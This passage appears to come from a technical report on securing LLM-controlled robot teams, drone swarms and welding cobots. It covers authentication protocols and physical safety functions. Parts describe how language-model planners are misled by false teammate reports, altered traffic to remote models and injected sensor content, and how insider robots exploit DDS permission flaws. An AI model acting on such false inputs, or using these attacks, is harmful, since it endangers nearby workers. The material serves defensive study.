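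The gate helped least against an insider when the planner proposed first, reducing unsafe actions only from 16 to 13. It also marked the highest proportion of messages as verified in this setting. Some of those messages may have been false, or the robots may have ignored the warnings on the rest, but the published counts aren't detailed enough to tell which happened.

They do suggest that the gate may warn too often. Across the six settings, it verified only 92 of 610 messages, so about 85 per cent carried a warning. On the handover task, all 103 messages carried one. Many of these warnings were presumably deserved, since every run included an attack. But if a team's honest messages seldom come with evidence, its robots will receive warnings almost constantly. They might then ignore useful reports and repeat one another's inspections, or start ignoring the warnings.

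A stricter gate could block every message it failed to verify, but at the rates in these tests, that would block most of the team's messages. A designer could instead block only unverified messages that affect dangerous actions, such as entering an area where people work, and let a robot act on an unverified report about a parcel's colour.

Huang and colleagues report no results for normal tasks without an attacker, so readers cannot tell how many honest messages the gate would flag or how much it would slow the work. Liu and colleagues argue that any test of a defence should report such drawbacks, including false stops, delays and the loss of successful tasks. They also warn that a supervising model may share the weaknesses of the planner it checks, especially if both rely on the same false description of the world. In the loading bay, a second language model would add little protection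 if it also had only A's report to go on.

### Altering traffic to a remote model

A robot's language model often runs on a provider's computers because a small robot cannot carry enough computing power. An attacker on the connection between the robot and the provider can change the robot's plan without deceiving or controlling any member of the team.

*Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (2026) distinguishes two versions of this attack. In the first, the attacker changes the sensor data or request before it reaches the model, so the model plans sensibly for a situation that doesn't exist. In the second, the model receives accurate input and makes a sound decision, but the attacker replaces its answer before it reaches the motors. The provider's record of the conversation would look normal in the second case, because the answer was changed after the model sent it.

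*From Prompts to Motors* (Shaikh, Varol and Virkki, 2025) studied attacks on messages to and from the language model in a robot vacuum cleaner. According to *SoK* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 96 papers on robots that use large AI models, the attacker could remove an obstacle from the information sent to the model, falsify what the robot told its user, or replace a safe motor command with an unsafe one. Such attacks would matter more on a robot carrying pallets than on a vacuum cleaner, which does little harm if it hits a chair leg. *From Prompts to Motors* did not test a robot carrying pallets.

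The attacker can also eavesdrop on the link or interrupt it. Nagaraja and colleagues note that the requests contain scene descriptions, coordinates and task history, which an eavesdropper could read on an unprotected link. Flooding the link with traffic would stop new plans from arriving, so the designer has to choose whether the robot then stops or continues with its last plan. A swarm faces a similar decision when drone 4 stops transmitting.

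How much an attacker gains from one connection depends on how the team's planning is arranged. If a remote central planner assigns work to eight robots, one altered answer can misdirect all eight. If each robot has its own model and connection, the attacker may have to alter one robot's traffic and rely on that robot's messages to spread the error. The claim gate would catch some of those messages but would not detect a change to the model's answer. These are inferences from how the systems work, because the vacuum cleaner study involved one robot and both Huang studies assumed that the attacker could not interfere with the connections.

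Encrypting the link and checking the provider's certificate would prevent an outsider from changing the traffic in either direction. Interception is therefore easier to deal with than a teammate that sends false messages, provided that the manufacturer sets up the protection correctly. An outsider could still see the size and timing of the messages, and Gong and colleagues cite work that used these to recognise cleaning sessions and household routines from a robot vacuum's traffic.

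Gong and colleagues also describe Net-GPT, in which an attacker positioned between a drone and its control station used a language model to generate messages that fitted the existing exchange and kept the hijacked session going. The attack does not require the drone to plan with a language model. As a defence, Gong and colleagues cite Santoso and Finn, who trained a neural network on a military ground robot's normal communications to detect interception in real time. Such a detector might detect altered traffic, but it would have less evidence of an attack if a captured robot in the team sent a false report at the usual time and in the usual format.

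### Older models and simulated robots

Neither Huang study includes a model released in 2026. The newest model, GPT-5.1, was more than a year old by December 2026, and the group did not use it in the August tests of planners, insiders and the gate. Results from GPT-3.5-Turbo, released in March 2023, are weak evidence of how a current model would behave.

They may be more relevant to robots already in use, because manufacturers don't always install the latest model. Unitree's technical staff told Huang and colleagues that the Go2-Air robots it was selling in China used Qwen3. An owner who wants to know how exposed a team is should therefore test the model its robots run.

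The evidence is mixed on whether better models will solve the problem. GPT-4o resisted insiders far better than GPT-3.5-Turbo when both had safety rules. In the May study, however, false claims tended to spread through more robots with the stronger models than with GPT-3.5-Turbo.

*RIPA* (June 2026), a study of a single robot, tested five models with false content that arrived through the robot's sensors, including text in its surroundings and invented laser scanner readings. Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, followed the false content in every attack run, while two models about a tenth of its size completely resisted direct attempts to override their instructions. A model with 4 billion parameters was about as vulnerable as the largest. The tests did not involve teammates, but they give another reason not to judge a planner's safety by its size.

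Few other studies can fill the gaps. By mid-August 2026, Liu and colleagues had collected 58 attack studies and 61 defence studies. Four of each covered messages between robots or other AI agents, and six attack studies and two defence studies covered networks, robot messaging software and remote services. Liu and colleagues caution that these numbers reflect what researchers have chosen to study, not how often attacks occur.

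Simulation adds further uncertainty. Huang and colleagues list sensor noise, network delays, motor limits and interruptions by people among the differences a deployed team would face. These could help or hinder an attacker. A blurred camera image might make B rely more on A's report, but a worker who sees six robots leave their zones can press a stop button. *Enhancing Reliability in LLM-Integrated Robotic Systems* (2025) compared a defence in simulation and on a physical robot with a camera and laser scanner, so such comparisons are practical, but it used one robot rather than a team.

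Neither Huang study reports testing robots that had independent safety functions. With them, a false report could still send B into the loading bay, but a protective stop that works without the language model might halt the robot before it reached anyone.

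## Authenticating robots and their messages

Before robot B can assess whether robot A's report about the loading bay is accurate, it has to verify that the report came from A. The same is true of a drone that receives the number 7 or a station computer that receives a job order. Cryptography can verify the sender, mostly with methods that are decades old. Robots that accept forged messages usually do so because somebody left the protection switched off or gave the same key to too many machines.

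### A mutual check between two drones

Suppose the real drone 7 returns to the hillside and first meets drone 4, another member of the swarm. Each has a private key, a certificate from the swarm's owner and a copy of the owner's public key. Either could be facing an impostor, so each has to check the other.

1. Drone 4 sends its name, a random number it has never used before and a temporary public key it has just generated.
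2. Drone 7 answers with its own name, random number, temporary key and certificate. It uses its permanent private key to sign both names, both random numbers and both temporary keys.
3. Drone 4 checks that the owner signed the certificate, that it names drone 7 and that it is still valid. It then uses the public key in the certificate to check drone 7's signature.
4. Drone 4 sends its own certificate and a signature over the same items, and drone 7 makes the same checks.
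5. Each drone combines the other's temporary public key with the secret half of its own. Both arrive at the same number, the session key, and confirm this by exchanging short codes computed from it.
6. Every later message carries a counter and a code, which the sender computes from the session key, its name, the counter and the content.

The fifth step is a Diffie-Hellman exchange. In a toy version, both drones know the numbers 5 and 23. Drone 4 picks the secret 6 and sends the remainder of $5^6$ divided by 23, which is 8. Drone 7 picks the secret 15 and sends the remainder of $5^{15}$ divided by 23, which is 19. Drone 4 then computes $19^6$ and drone 7 computes $8^{15}$. Each divides by 23 and gets a remainder of 2. An eavesdropper sees 8 and 19 but does not see either secret. With numbers this small, anyone could try every possibility, so real systems use numbers of about 77 digits or more.

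| Part of the exchange | Attack it stops | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh random number | Replay of an old exchange | An impostor who has the private key |
| Signed reply | Impersonation with a copied certificate | The same impostor |
| Certificate check | Impersonation with a home-made key pair | A certificate issued to the wrong device |
| Signed temporary keys and session key | Interception by someone who substitutes their own keys | Blocking, and study of message size and timing |
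| Code on every message | Alteration and forgery | False content from a genuine member |
| Counter | Replay and reordering | Delay, unless the receiver also checks the time |

Leaving out the names in the signed reply, which may look redundant, can let an attacker defeat the exchange. *User-Guided Verification of Security Protocols via Sound Animation* (2024) reconstructs the standard example, a man-in-the-middle attack that Gavin Lowe found in 1995 on a protocol published in 1978. In a swarm version of this attack, drone 4 starts an exchange with drone 9, which an attacker controls. Drone 9 poses as drone 4 to drone 7 and passes drone 7's answers to drone 4 as its own. Drone 7 then accepts drone 9 as drone 4. Lowe's correction adds the responder's name to the reply, so drone 4 detects drone 7's name in place of drone 9's and stops.

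The exchange of codes in the fifth step is called key confirmation. *Formal Verification of Permission Voucher* (2024) lists it as a separate property because two devices can each finish a key exchange and still hold different keys, for example if someone tampers with a message. *LSEG* (2025), a protocol for smart-grid devices, follows much the same order as the drones: signatures and certificates first, then temporary keys, then a value that both sides must compute identically. Its first step uses timestamps, so both devices need roughly the right time.

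### MAVLink signing for drones

MAVLink is the message format that many small drones use to talk to their ground stations, including those running the open-source flight software PX4 and ArduPilot. Its second version offers message signing, which covers the last step of the sequence but not the five before it. All the devices hold the same 32-byte secret key. According to MAVLink's *Message Signing (Authentication)*, the sender computes

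$$\text{signature} = \text{first 48 bits of SHA-256}(\text{key} \,\|\, \text{header} \,\|\, \text{payload} \,\|\, \text{checksum} \,\|\, \text{link ID} \,\|\, \text{timestamp})$$

SHA-256 turns any data into 256 bits that look random, and the symbol $\|$ joins items end to end. The header includes the sender's number, so changing that number from 7 to 4 in transit makes the check fail. The link ID, timestamp and signature add 13 bytes to each message, so a typical position message grows by about a third, from 40 bytes to 53.

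Cutting the signature to 48 bits saves space at little risk. One random guess in about 281 trillion would pass, so an attacker sending 1,000 forgeries a second would need about 8,900 years on average. A poorly chosen key is a greater danger. The specification lets operators generate the key from a typed phrase. Anyone who records a few signed messages can then test likely phrases on their own computer without contacting the drone, an attack that a random key prevents.

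The timestamp counts units of 10 microseconds since the start of 2015 and must rise with every message. A receiver rejects any message older than the last one from the same sender on the same link. If the sender is new, the timestamp can be up to a minute behind the receiver's own. These rules depend on the receiver having the correct time. PX4's *MAVLink Message Signing* explains that operators turn off most drones by pulling out the battery, so the stored time usually goes back to when the operator last set the key. A drone that restarts without another source of time might accept commands recorded the day before, until satellite signals or a newer signed message corrects its clock.

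PX4 leaves MAVLink message signing off and accepts every message until someone installs a key. PX4's *MAVLink Security Hardening for Production Deployments* warns that without a key, any device able to reach the link can upload a new mission or end the flight. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-1579* (2026) records this default as a critical flaw, with a score of 9.3 or 9.8 out of 10 depending on the version of the scale. The record in NIST's database links to a CISA advisory and to PX4's instructions, since the remedy is a change of settings. ArduPilot likewise leaves securing the control link to the user and treats all the autopilot's interfaces as trusted by default.

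Operators need to install the first key over a trusted connection such as USB. Until then, the drone has nothing to check a new key against, so a stranger on the radio link could install one and lock the owner out. To regain access, the owner would have to delete the key file from the drone's memory card.

Even with signing on, PX4 accepts a few kinds of unsigned message. One is the heartbeat, which devices send to announce their presence, so a swarm that counted its members by their heartbeats would still count fake members. PX4 accepts unsigned warnings about nearby aircraft only on a link set up for a traffic receiver, because otherwise anyone could report a fake aircraft for the drone to avoid.

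The shared key is the main weakness for a swarm, because whoever captures one drone can sign orders as the ground station. PX4 stores the key on the memory card, where anyone holding the drone can read it. It also blocks key changes while a drone is armed (ready to fly or flying). This protects against accidents and mid-air hijacking, but the other drones would have to land before their owner could change their keys to shut out the captured one.

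Where available, PX4 recommends protecting the link with an encrypted radio or a virtual private network instead. Both use standard cryptography that experts have reviewed, whereas nobody has audited PX4's signing implementation.

### DDS Security and SROS 2

Robots that run ROS 2 exchange data through the Data Distribution Service (DDS). A program publishes messages to a named channel, or topic, and other programs subscribe to it. This traffic is unencrypted by default. The DDS Security standard adds protection, and the SROS 2 tools create the necessary keys and files.

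*Robot Operating System 2* (2022) describes how, with this protection on, programs authenticate each other with public-key signatures and derive an encryption key from a secret they agree on. They then protect messages with AES-GCM, which encrypts the content and adds a code that reveals any change. An authority run by the owner also signs a permission file for each participant, listing the topics it may publish or subscribe to. A warehouse robot might be allowed only to publish its own position and subscribe to its own orders.

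Setting this up is laborious. *SROS2* (2022) warns that distributing the access-control files remains prone to human error. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026) cites surveys in which many systems were only partly configured, leaving them open to replays and unauthorised subscriptions even though their developers believed they were using ROS 2 security. Encryption alone does not stop a replay, because a recorded message still decrypts when it is sent again. The receiver also has to reject old sequence numbers and messages from earlier sessions.

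Configuring Secure ROS 2 correctly does not remove every flaw. In *On the (In)Security of Secure ROS2* (2022), Deng, Xu and colleagues reduced more than 500,000 lines of code to 23 functions that matter for communication. They built a formal model from these functions and used a program to search it for violations of six security requirements. The search found four flaws. Exploiting any of them requires an insider who controls one robot with valid credentials.

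A robot has two ways to keep permissions that its owner has withdrawn. When the owner issues a new permission file, the old one still has a valid signature, so the robot can save a copy and present it again. It can also refuse to restart its programs, because DDS reads the permissions only when a program starts.

In a simulated airport, a cleaning robot received permission to operate the automatic doors in each zone it cleaned. By keeping its old files, it gradually gained control of the doors in every zone and could shut them in front of other robots. In a simulated campus, a robot kept access to a topic that carried another robot's position. It sent false positions there more often than the other robot sent true ones, and the control station planned a route that led the other robot into an obstacle.

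Deng and colleagues repeated the position attack on three small wheeled robots. The victim ran into walls and other robots when its obstacle avoidance was off. With obstacle avoidance on, it stopped because its sensor readings conflicted with its orders. The attack still disrupted the work, but obstacle avoidance, which did not depend on the messages, prevented the collision.

The other two flaws leak information. A default setting signed messages without hiding who exchanged them, so an insider could map the network and work out what each robot was doing. Many official example projects gave every robot one permission file that described all the others.

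ROS 2's maintainers responded by documenting how to revoke old certificates by hand. Deng and colleagues proposed a more thorough remedy, in which the sender encrypts each message for named recipients, and recipients check the sender's key against a list from the owner. The honest robots enforce the rules, so it no longer matters what a dishonest robot does with its own files. The earlier attacks failed when the researchers repeated them against this defence. But an honest robot that is out of range will miss an updated list, and an insider can still flood the network.

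An owner can also limit old permissions by giving them short expiry dates, provided that the software checks the dates. NIST's *CVE-2025-24807 Detail* records that Fast DDS, a widely used version of DDS, accepted permission files from an authority whose own certificate had expired. The developers fixed this in version 3.2.0 and in updates to older versions. In December 2025, Tenable's *CVE-2025-67108* (2025) listed another flaw, in how Fast DDS 3.3 checked for revocation, with the maximum severity score of 10. The same entry put the likelihood of exploitation at 0.03 per cent, so the score reflects the potential harm more than current attacks.

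When one authority signs both identities and permissions, as it does by default in SROS 2, a known flaw lets a robot sign its own permission file and have others accept it. Owners can avoid this by using a separate authority for each.

Credentials are also vulnerable where the robot stores them. *Credential Masquerading and OpenSSL Spy* (DiLuoffo, Michalson and Sunar, 2019) reports two attacks on a robot from the inside. One changed the settings file that records where the credentials are. The other used a spy process to target OpenSSL, the library that does the cryptography. DDS Security relies on the operating system being sound but does not keep checking that it is. The remedies are to keep the keys in a protected chip and to use attestation, in which the robot proves to another computer that its software is unaltered.

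*Security and Performance Considerations in ROS 2* (2018) criticised an early version for lacking forward secrecy, which prevents a stolen key from decrypting previously recorded traffic. The criticism may be too broad, because one of the two key-exchange methods the paper lists is named for temporary keys, which provide forward secrecy if each side deletes them after use. Buyers should check that their system deletes them.

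### Secure OPC UA in the factory

OPC UA, the standard that can carry job orders to the welding cell, works similarly. The production server and the station computer each hold a certificate and a list of the certificates they trust. They exchange random values, derive temporary keys and protect each message with a code and a sequence number. The user or program at one end logs in separately, and the machine at the other end controls what that login may do.

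The installer chooses one of three modes for the connection. With "None", an interceptor can change job B's priority from 5 to 9. With "Sign", the interceptor can still read the 5, but the station computer will reject the message if the interceptor changes it. "Sign and encrypt" also hides the number.

Many installers have configured OPC UA insecurely. Dahlmanns, Lohmöller and colleagues (2020), in *Easing the Conscience with OPC UA*, scanned the internet for OPC UA systems and found security problems in 92 per cent of those they could reach. The security functions were disabled on 24 per cent. Several hundred devices shared one certificate, so the owner of any of them could have impersonated the rest. Systems exposed to the internet are probably less secure than average, but the software gives installers the same options behind a firewall.

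A secure connection also protects a message only between its two endpoints. The production server may send a signed order to the station computer, which then passes it to the robot controller over a second connection. Even if both connections are secure, an intruder on the station computer can change the 5 to a 9 before the order is passed on. To detect this, the production server would have to sign the order itself, and the controller would have to check that signature as well as the one on the connection.

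### Keys for a swarm that keeps changing

Pairwise session keys suit a factory, where a cobot talks to a few fixed machines. In a swarm, a drone needs to broadcast its position to all its neighbours in one message. If it shares a different key with each of eleven neighbours, the message must carry eleven authentication codes. A group key needs only one code, but it has the same weakness as MAVLink's shared key.

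Signing each broadcast identifies the sender but takes more computing. TESLA, which Perrig, Song and colleagues described in an internet standards document in 2005, avoids signing every message by having receivers wait before they can check it. Drone 4 makes a chain of keys in which each key is the hash of the next, and signs the first. It attaches a code made with key 50 to a position message and reveals key 50 half a second later. Its neighbours hash key 50, confirm that the result matches key 49, which they already have, and then check the message. A forger who hears key 50 can't use it, because the neighbours no longer accept new messages made with that key. The drones need roughly synchronised clocks, and a drone flying at 15 metres a second covers 7.5 metres before its neighbours can trust its position. That delay is acceptable for dividing up a hillside but too long for avoiding a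 collision.

Some swarms rely on the radio network for authentication. SAE, the password-based handshake in WPA3 Wi-Fi, lets devices connect directly to one another in a mesh. *What a Mesh* (2026) used a program that searches for attacks on protocols and found that devices strictly following the written specification could accept replayed messages, which broke authentication in the model. A small change to the specification removed the attack. Another part of the standard already contains an instruction to ignore such replays, so products that follow it may be safe. Even a sound handshake shows only that a device knows the network's password.

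Removing a captured drone is harder than admitting a new one, because somebody first has to notice the loss. If the swarm uses a group key, the owner then has to send a new one to each of the eleven remaining drones, encrypted with that drone's own key. In a very large swarm, a tree of shared keys reduces this work. To remove one of 1,024 drones, the owner sends 19 encrypted keys instead of 1,023, and each drone stores only 11 keys.

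If drone 3 is behind a ridge when the new key goes out, it returns with the old one. The others must not accept that key, since the attacker has it too. Drone 3 must repeat the mutual check with its own certificate before it receives the new group key. This works only if its neighbours know that the owner has revoked drone 7's certificate but not drone 3's, but some of them may have been out of range too.

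Short-lived certificates reduce this dependence on messages. If each certificate lasts 30 minutes, a captured drone loses its membership within 30 minutes even if no revocation notice gets through. But an uncompromised drone that spends 31 minutes behind the ridge also loses its membership and must reach an issuer to rejoin. The owner has to weigh how long the links usually fail against how much harm a captured drone could do before its certificate expires.

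### Secrets tied to hardware

An attacker who captures a drone should at least be unable to copy its key to other machines. A physically unclonable function (PUF) is a circuit whose output depends on tiny manufacturing differences between chips. Before the flight, the owner sends the chip many inputs and records the outputs. Later, a ground station sends one of those inputs as a challenge and compares the answer with the recorded output. The drone doesn't have to store a secret in memory, so an attacker has no key file to steal.

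*Securing Cross-Domain Internet of Drones* (2025) combines a physical unclonable function (PUF) with radio fingerprints, and its threat model lets the attacker capture a drone, read its memory and try to clone it. *P3CDA* (2026), another scheme for drones, assumes that the attacker can obtain session keys and long-term keys. Both used ProVerif, an automated tool for finding flaws in protocols. Such a tool has to assume that an attacker cannot predict the output of a secure component, so it can find a mistake in the messages but cannot show that a particular chip is unpredictable.

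Researchers have found that several are not. In a common design, the arbiter PUF, two electrical signals race through a row of stages, and the output is 1 or 0 depending on which arrives first. Each bit of the input sets whether the signals cross over at one stage. The small delays add up, so the output follows a simple rule:

$$r = \text{sign}(w_1\phi_1 + w_2\phi_2 + \dots + w_{k+1}\phi_{k+1})$$

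Each $\phi_i$ is $+1$ or $-1$, and anyone who knows the input can compute it. The weights $w_i$ describe the delays in the chip. A 64-stage chip has only 65 weights, and standard machine learning can estimate them from examples. Rührmair, Sehnke and colleagues (2010), in *Modeling Attacks on Physical Unclonable Functions*, needed 2,555 simulated input-output pairs and 0.13 seconds to predict the output of such a chip with 99 per cent accuracy.

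Designers responded by combining several rows. Becker (2015), in *The Gap Between Promise and Reality*, broke a commercial radio tag with a PUF of this kind after spending less than 200 milliseconds recording four runs of its protocol, and then impersonated the tag with another device. Another type of PUF uses the pattern of ones and zeros that appears when a memory chip powers up. Helfmeier, Boit and colleagues (2013), in *Cloning Physically Unclonable Functions*, physically copied one by altering a second chip with a focused ion beam. This requires laboratory equipment and possession of the original, so it threatens a cheap drone much less than an attack that needs only recorded messages.

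Even a perfect PUF protects only against copying. Whoever holds drone 7 can use its PUF to answer challenges just as the owner did. A protected chip that stores a private key has the same limit, because even if it never reveals the key, it will sign whatever the drone's software sends it. Attestation helps if the chip uses the key only when the original software is running.

### What authentication costs

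A shared-key code takes little computation. On an ARM Cortex-M4 running at 168 megahertz, the kind of small processor that many flight controllers use, hashing a short MAVLink message takes a few thousand cycles, or tens of microseconds. Public-key signatures take longer. *Curve25519 for the Cortex-M4 and beyond* (Fujii and Aranha, 2017) reports about 0.5 million cycles to sign with Ed25519, a common signature method with short keys, and about 1.3 million to check a signature. At 168 megahertz, these take about 3 and 8 milliseconds.

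The difference matters most in fast control loops. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* puts the usual rate for controlling a four-legged robot at 100 to 1,000 messages a second. At 1,000 messages a second, the robot has one millisecond for each, so this processor could not sign every message, but it could sign once at the start and then use the session key. The survey adds that guaranteeing delivery as well as encrypting adds further overhead to each message.

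A large quantum computer could break Ed25519 and the other public-key methods now in common use. In 2024 NIST published ML-DSA, a signature standard meant to resist such a machine, but its signatures are much larger. ML-DSA-44, the smallest version, has 2,420-byte signatures, compared with 64 bytes for Ed25519. A MAVLink payload holds at most 255 bytes, so an ML-DSA-44 signature needs ten payloads instead of one.

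The table gives figures for a telemetry link that carries 5,760 bytes a second and randomly loses 5 per cent of messages. Each message also has 12 bytes of header and checksum. The ML-DSA times are rounded from pqm4, a public collection of measurements on the same type of processor.

| | Ed25519 | ML-DSA-44 |
|---|---|---|
| Public key | 32 bytes | 1,312 bytes |
| Signature | 64 bytes | 2,420 bytes |
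| Payloads per signature | 1 | 10 |
| Bytes sent, with headers and checksums | 76 | 2,540 |
| Time on the link | 0.013 s | 0.44 s |
| Chance that the whole signature arrives at the first try | 95% | 60% |
| Time to sign | about 3 ms | about 24 ms |
| Time to check | about 8 ms | about 9 ms |

The radio is the bottleneck, because a drone that signed ten positions a second with ML-DSA-44 would need more than four times the link's capacity for the signatures alone. The radio also uses most of the energy. If the processor draws 0.15 watts and the radio 0.5, signing takes about 0.004 joules and sending the signature takes 0.22. A quadrotor that needs 100 watts to hover uses that much in about two milliseconds, so the energy is a minor concern for it, but it could be a serious one for a coin-sized robot that runs on a small battery.

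A swarm can avoid most of this by using the large signatures only in the mutual check. Each drone sends its own signature and a certificate, which contains its public key and the owner's signature. With temporary keys from ML-KEM-512, the smallest version of the companion standard for agreeing on keys, one check takes at least 13,872 bytes, or 2.4 seconds on this link, compared with about 384 bytes for the older methods. If all 66 pairs in a swarm of twelve share one radio channel, the new checks take more than two and a half minutes, or a little over a minute if the certificates are loaded before take-off. After that, the drones use short codes, which are no larger than before.

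### Cryptography that owners can replace

Industrial robots often work for 10 to 15 years, so a cobot installed in 2026 may still be running in 2041. Its designers cannot know which authentication methods will be secure by then, because a method that experts trust can fail suddenly.

In July 2022, NIST picked SIKE, a key-agreement method meant to resist quantum computers, for further study as a possible standard. Weeks later, *An Efficient Key Recovery Attack on SIDH* (Castryck and Decru, 2022) described an attack that broke SIKE's smallest version in about an hour on one core of an ordinary processor. The attack does not affect ML-KEM and ML-DSA, which rest on different mathematical problems, but a robot that could use only SIKE would have lost its protection that summer.

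NIST's draft plan of November 2024, *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards*, would disallow Ed25519 and similar older methods after 2035. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, in *Timelines for migration to post-quantum cryptography* (2025), sets the same year for completing the switch to post-quantum methods. A cobot that works until 2041 would still be in use six years after that date.

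A design with replaceable signature methods labels each key and signature with its method and leaves room for larger keys and signatures. It also lets the owner install a new root key, on which all the certificates depend. Once every machine has the new method, the robot must be able to stop accepting the old one. Otherwise an attacker could pretend to be an outdated machine and ask for the old, weak method. During the change, a robot can require signatures from both methods, so that an attacker has to break both.

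The software that checks updates needs the most care. If an attacker can forge the manufacturer's signature on an update, they can replace every other protection. Some robots keep this check in memory that nobody can rewrite, so a signature method that fails stays there for the life of the machine. Unitree robots had keys written into their software, and fixing this required an update on each robot. If the keys had been in unchangeable memory, each robot would have needed a new part.

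A quantum computer would give little help in guessing the random 32-byte key used in MAVLink signing. But if the operator sends that key over a connection protected by an older public-key method, someone could record the exchange now and decrypt it years later with a quantum computer. Operators should therefore deliver the key by cable or change it regularly.

### Permissions that limit a stolen certificate

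Authentication cannot stop an attacker who has a working private key, so the owner has to limit what each key can do. Suppose a warehouse has 200 robots. If every certificate lets its holder command any robot, one stolen key endangers all 200, as the Shark vacuum's key did on a larger scale. If each certificate lets a robot publish only its own position and receive only its own orders, the thief can falsify one robot's position. Other robots may still use that false position in their planning, but the thief cannot command them directly.

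Surve, Shabtai and Elovici (2025), in *SoK: Cybersecurity Assessment of Humanoid Ecosystem*, recommend a check at every point where parts of a robot's system connect. Each should enforce who may communicate, what they may send and whether it is within safe bounds, and keep a record. For the welding cell, the rules might look like this:

| Sender | May send | May not send |
|---|---|---|
| Production server | Job orders from an approved list, with priorities from 1 to 8 | Programs, speeds or safety settings |
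| Operator's pendant | Start, pause and resume | New programs |
| Developer's computer | New programs, while the arm is stopped | Job orders, or anything while the arm is running |
| Maintenance account | Safety settings, with a second person's approval | Anything outside a booked visit |

An attacker with the production server's key could still reorder jobs A and B, because the server is supposed to set their order. But the attacker could not double the arm's speed or change its payload setting. The limit on priorities would block a 9 but not an 8, so a range check achieves little when the harmful value is also a normal one.

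*A Zero-Trust Approach to Autonomic Swarm Security, Resilience, and Safety*, from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, applies the same reasoning to drones. It recommends authenticating every contact and assuming that some threats are already inside the swarm, to limit the damage from an attack on one drone. It also proposes that drones discount data from a member they believe to be faulty or under attack. The paper sets out principles but does not report how well they work.

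Narrow permissions take effort to maintain. If an engineer makes them too narrow, a robot may be unable to report a rare fault, and the quickest fix is to allow everything. Engineers also have to remove permissions when a job ends. The airport cleaning robot received only the permissions it needed for one zone at a time, but the old ones kept working, so it could eventually open every door in the terminal.

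### Genuine messages that are false or unsafe

*Seeing is Not Believing* (2026) points out that SROS 2 protects a message only once it enters the secured system, and cannot establish whether the data match the robot's physical state. A drone misled by false satellite signals therefore passes every check in the sequence. The swarm has to compare the drone's reported position with other evidence, just as the robots in the warehouse must look into the loading bay before acting on A's report.

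An authentic message can also be dangerous. The production server may send a properly signed order for job B, with the right priority and a fresh sequence number, while the worker's hands are still in the clamp. The station computer can verify that the order came from the server, but the order contains no information about where the worker is.

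## How attacks become physical harm and what safety functions stop

Job B can injure the worker only if several things happen in order. The station computer has to accept the order, and the arm has to move somewhere the worker does not expect. The cell's safety functions then have to fail or not cover the situation, and the arm has to hit the worker hard enough to injure them. A designer can prevent the injury by stopping any one of these steps, even if the attack has succeeded up to that point.

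| Step | In the welding cell | What could break the chain |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted command | The station computer runs job B early | A signature check, if someone altered the order; a rule that B waits for a wired button |
| Changed motion | The arm goes to the loading station while the worker is there | Fixed limits on where the arm may go and how fast |
| Failed or missing safety function | No sensor detects the worker's hands, or the arm stops too late | A separate safety controller with the right settings |
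| Contact | The arm presses a hand against the clamp | Limited force, soft surfaces and room to pull away |

Safety engineers traditionally rate a risk by multiplying how likely an accident is by how severe it would be. Suppose a fault sends the arm to the loading station at a random time once in 1,000 shifts, and the worker's hands are in the clamp for a quarter of each shift. The arm would reach the station while the worker's hands are there about once in 4,000 shifts. An attacker who can read the cell's status messages can wait until the worker opens the clamp and send the arm there on the first day.

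This difference causes conflict between safety and security teams, according to *Challenges in the Safety-Security Co-Assurance of Collaborative Industrial Robots* (Gleirscher, Johnson and colleagues, 2020). The paper recommends that the teams work separately but meet at agreed points to exchange findings and settle trade-offs. In the welding cell, the safety team might assume that the arm never exceeds 0.5 metres a second. The security team would then have to find out who can change that speed.

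### Stopping, keeping away and pressing gently

Gleirscher and colleagues summarise four ways for a cobot to work near people. In a safety-rated monitored stop, the arm stands still with its power on while someone is in the shared area. In hand guiding, it moves only when the operator pushes it. Speed and separation monitoring slows or stops the arm as a person comes closer. Power and force limiting allows contact but restricts how hard the arm can push.

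A cell can switch between these modes. For a welding cell like the one in the earlier examples, Gleirscher and colleagues derived the following rules from a preliminary safety analysis.

| Situation | Response | When normal work resumes |
|---|---|---|
| Worker and arm use the hand-over area together | Monitored stop | After the worker leaves |
| Worker approaches the area while the arm is bringing a part there | Power and force limiting | After the worker leaves |
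| Worker enters the cell while the arm is moving or the welder is on | Welder off; speed and separation monitoring | After the worker leaves and acknowledges a notice |
| Worker is near the welding spot during welding | Welder off; monitored stop | After the worker leaves and acknowledges a notice |

The first rule would defeat the reordered queue. When the arm arrived early at the loading station, the cell would detect the worker there and stop the arm, however genuine the order looked. This works only if the sensor can detect hands in a clamp and its signal doesn't pass through a computer the attacker controls.

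Force limiting is the last protection before an injury. Designers build the arm from light parts, cover it with soft surfaces and measure the force at its joints so that it stops when it meets resistance. The energy of a moving arm is $\tfrac{1}{2}mv^2$, so it rises with the square of the speed. If the moving parts act like a 10-kilogram mass, an attacker who raises their speed from 0.25 to 1 metre a second increases their energy sixteenfold, from about 0.3 to 5 joules.

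A force limit also offers little protection from a hot or sharp tool. A welding torch, for example, can burn someone without pushing on them. Gleirscher and colleagues point out that the process, the tool or the workpiece is often more dangerous than the robot.

A robot can also harm a worker by trapping them. In 1981 a robot at a Kawasaki Heavy Industries plant in Japan pinned Kenji Urada, a 37-year-old worker, against another machine and killed him. Alzola Kirschgens and colleagues recount that opening the fence around the robot would have cut its power, but Urada had apparently jumped over it. Stopping a cobot may not be enough to free a worker if the arm locks its joints while a hand is caught beneath it, so the worker also needs a way to push the arm back.

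### A safe distance at one speed

Speed and separation monitoring depends on a distance that someone has to calculate. When a sensor detects a person at that distance, the arm must be able to stop before the two meet. In a simplified version, the person keeps walking towards the arm at speed $v_h$. The arm moves towards the person at speed $v_r$, takes a time $t_r$ to react and then brakes at a constant rate $a$. The distance needed is

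$$S = v_h\left(t_r + \frac{v_r}{a}\right) + v_r t_r + \frac{v_r^2}{2a}$$

The table uses a walking speed of 1.6 metres per second, a reaction time of 0.1 seconds and a braking deceleration of 1.67 metres per second squared.

| | Arm at 0.5 m/s | Arm at 1.5 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Time to brake | 0.3 s | 0.9 s |
| Distance the person walks | 0.64 m | 1.60 m |
| Distance the arm moves before braking | 0.05 m | 0.15 m |
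| Distance the arm moves while braking | 0.075 m | 0.675 m |
| Total | about 0.77 m | about 2.43 m |

If the installer sets the sensor to detect workers at 0.77 metres for an arm that moves at 0.5 metres a second, an attacker can make that distance too short by raising the speed to 1.5 metres a second. The safety system still works as designed, with the sensor detecting the worker at 0.77 metres and the arm braking. But the arm and the worker collide about a quarter of a second later, when the arm is still moving at about 1.2 metres a second, more than twice the speed the installer planned for.

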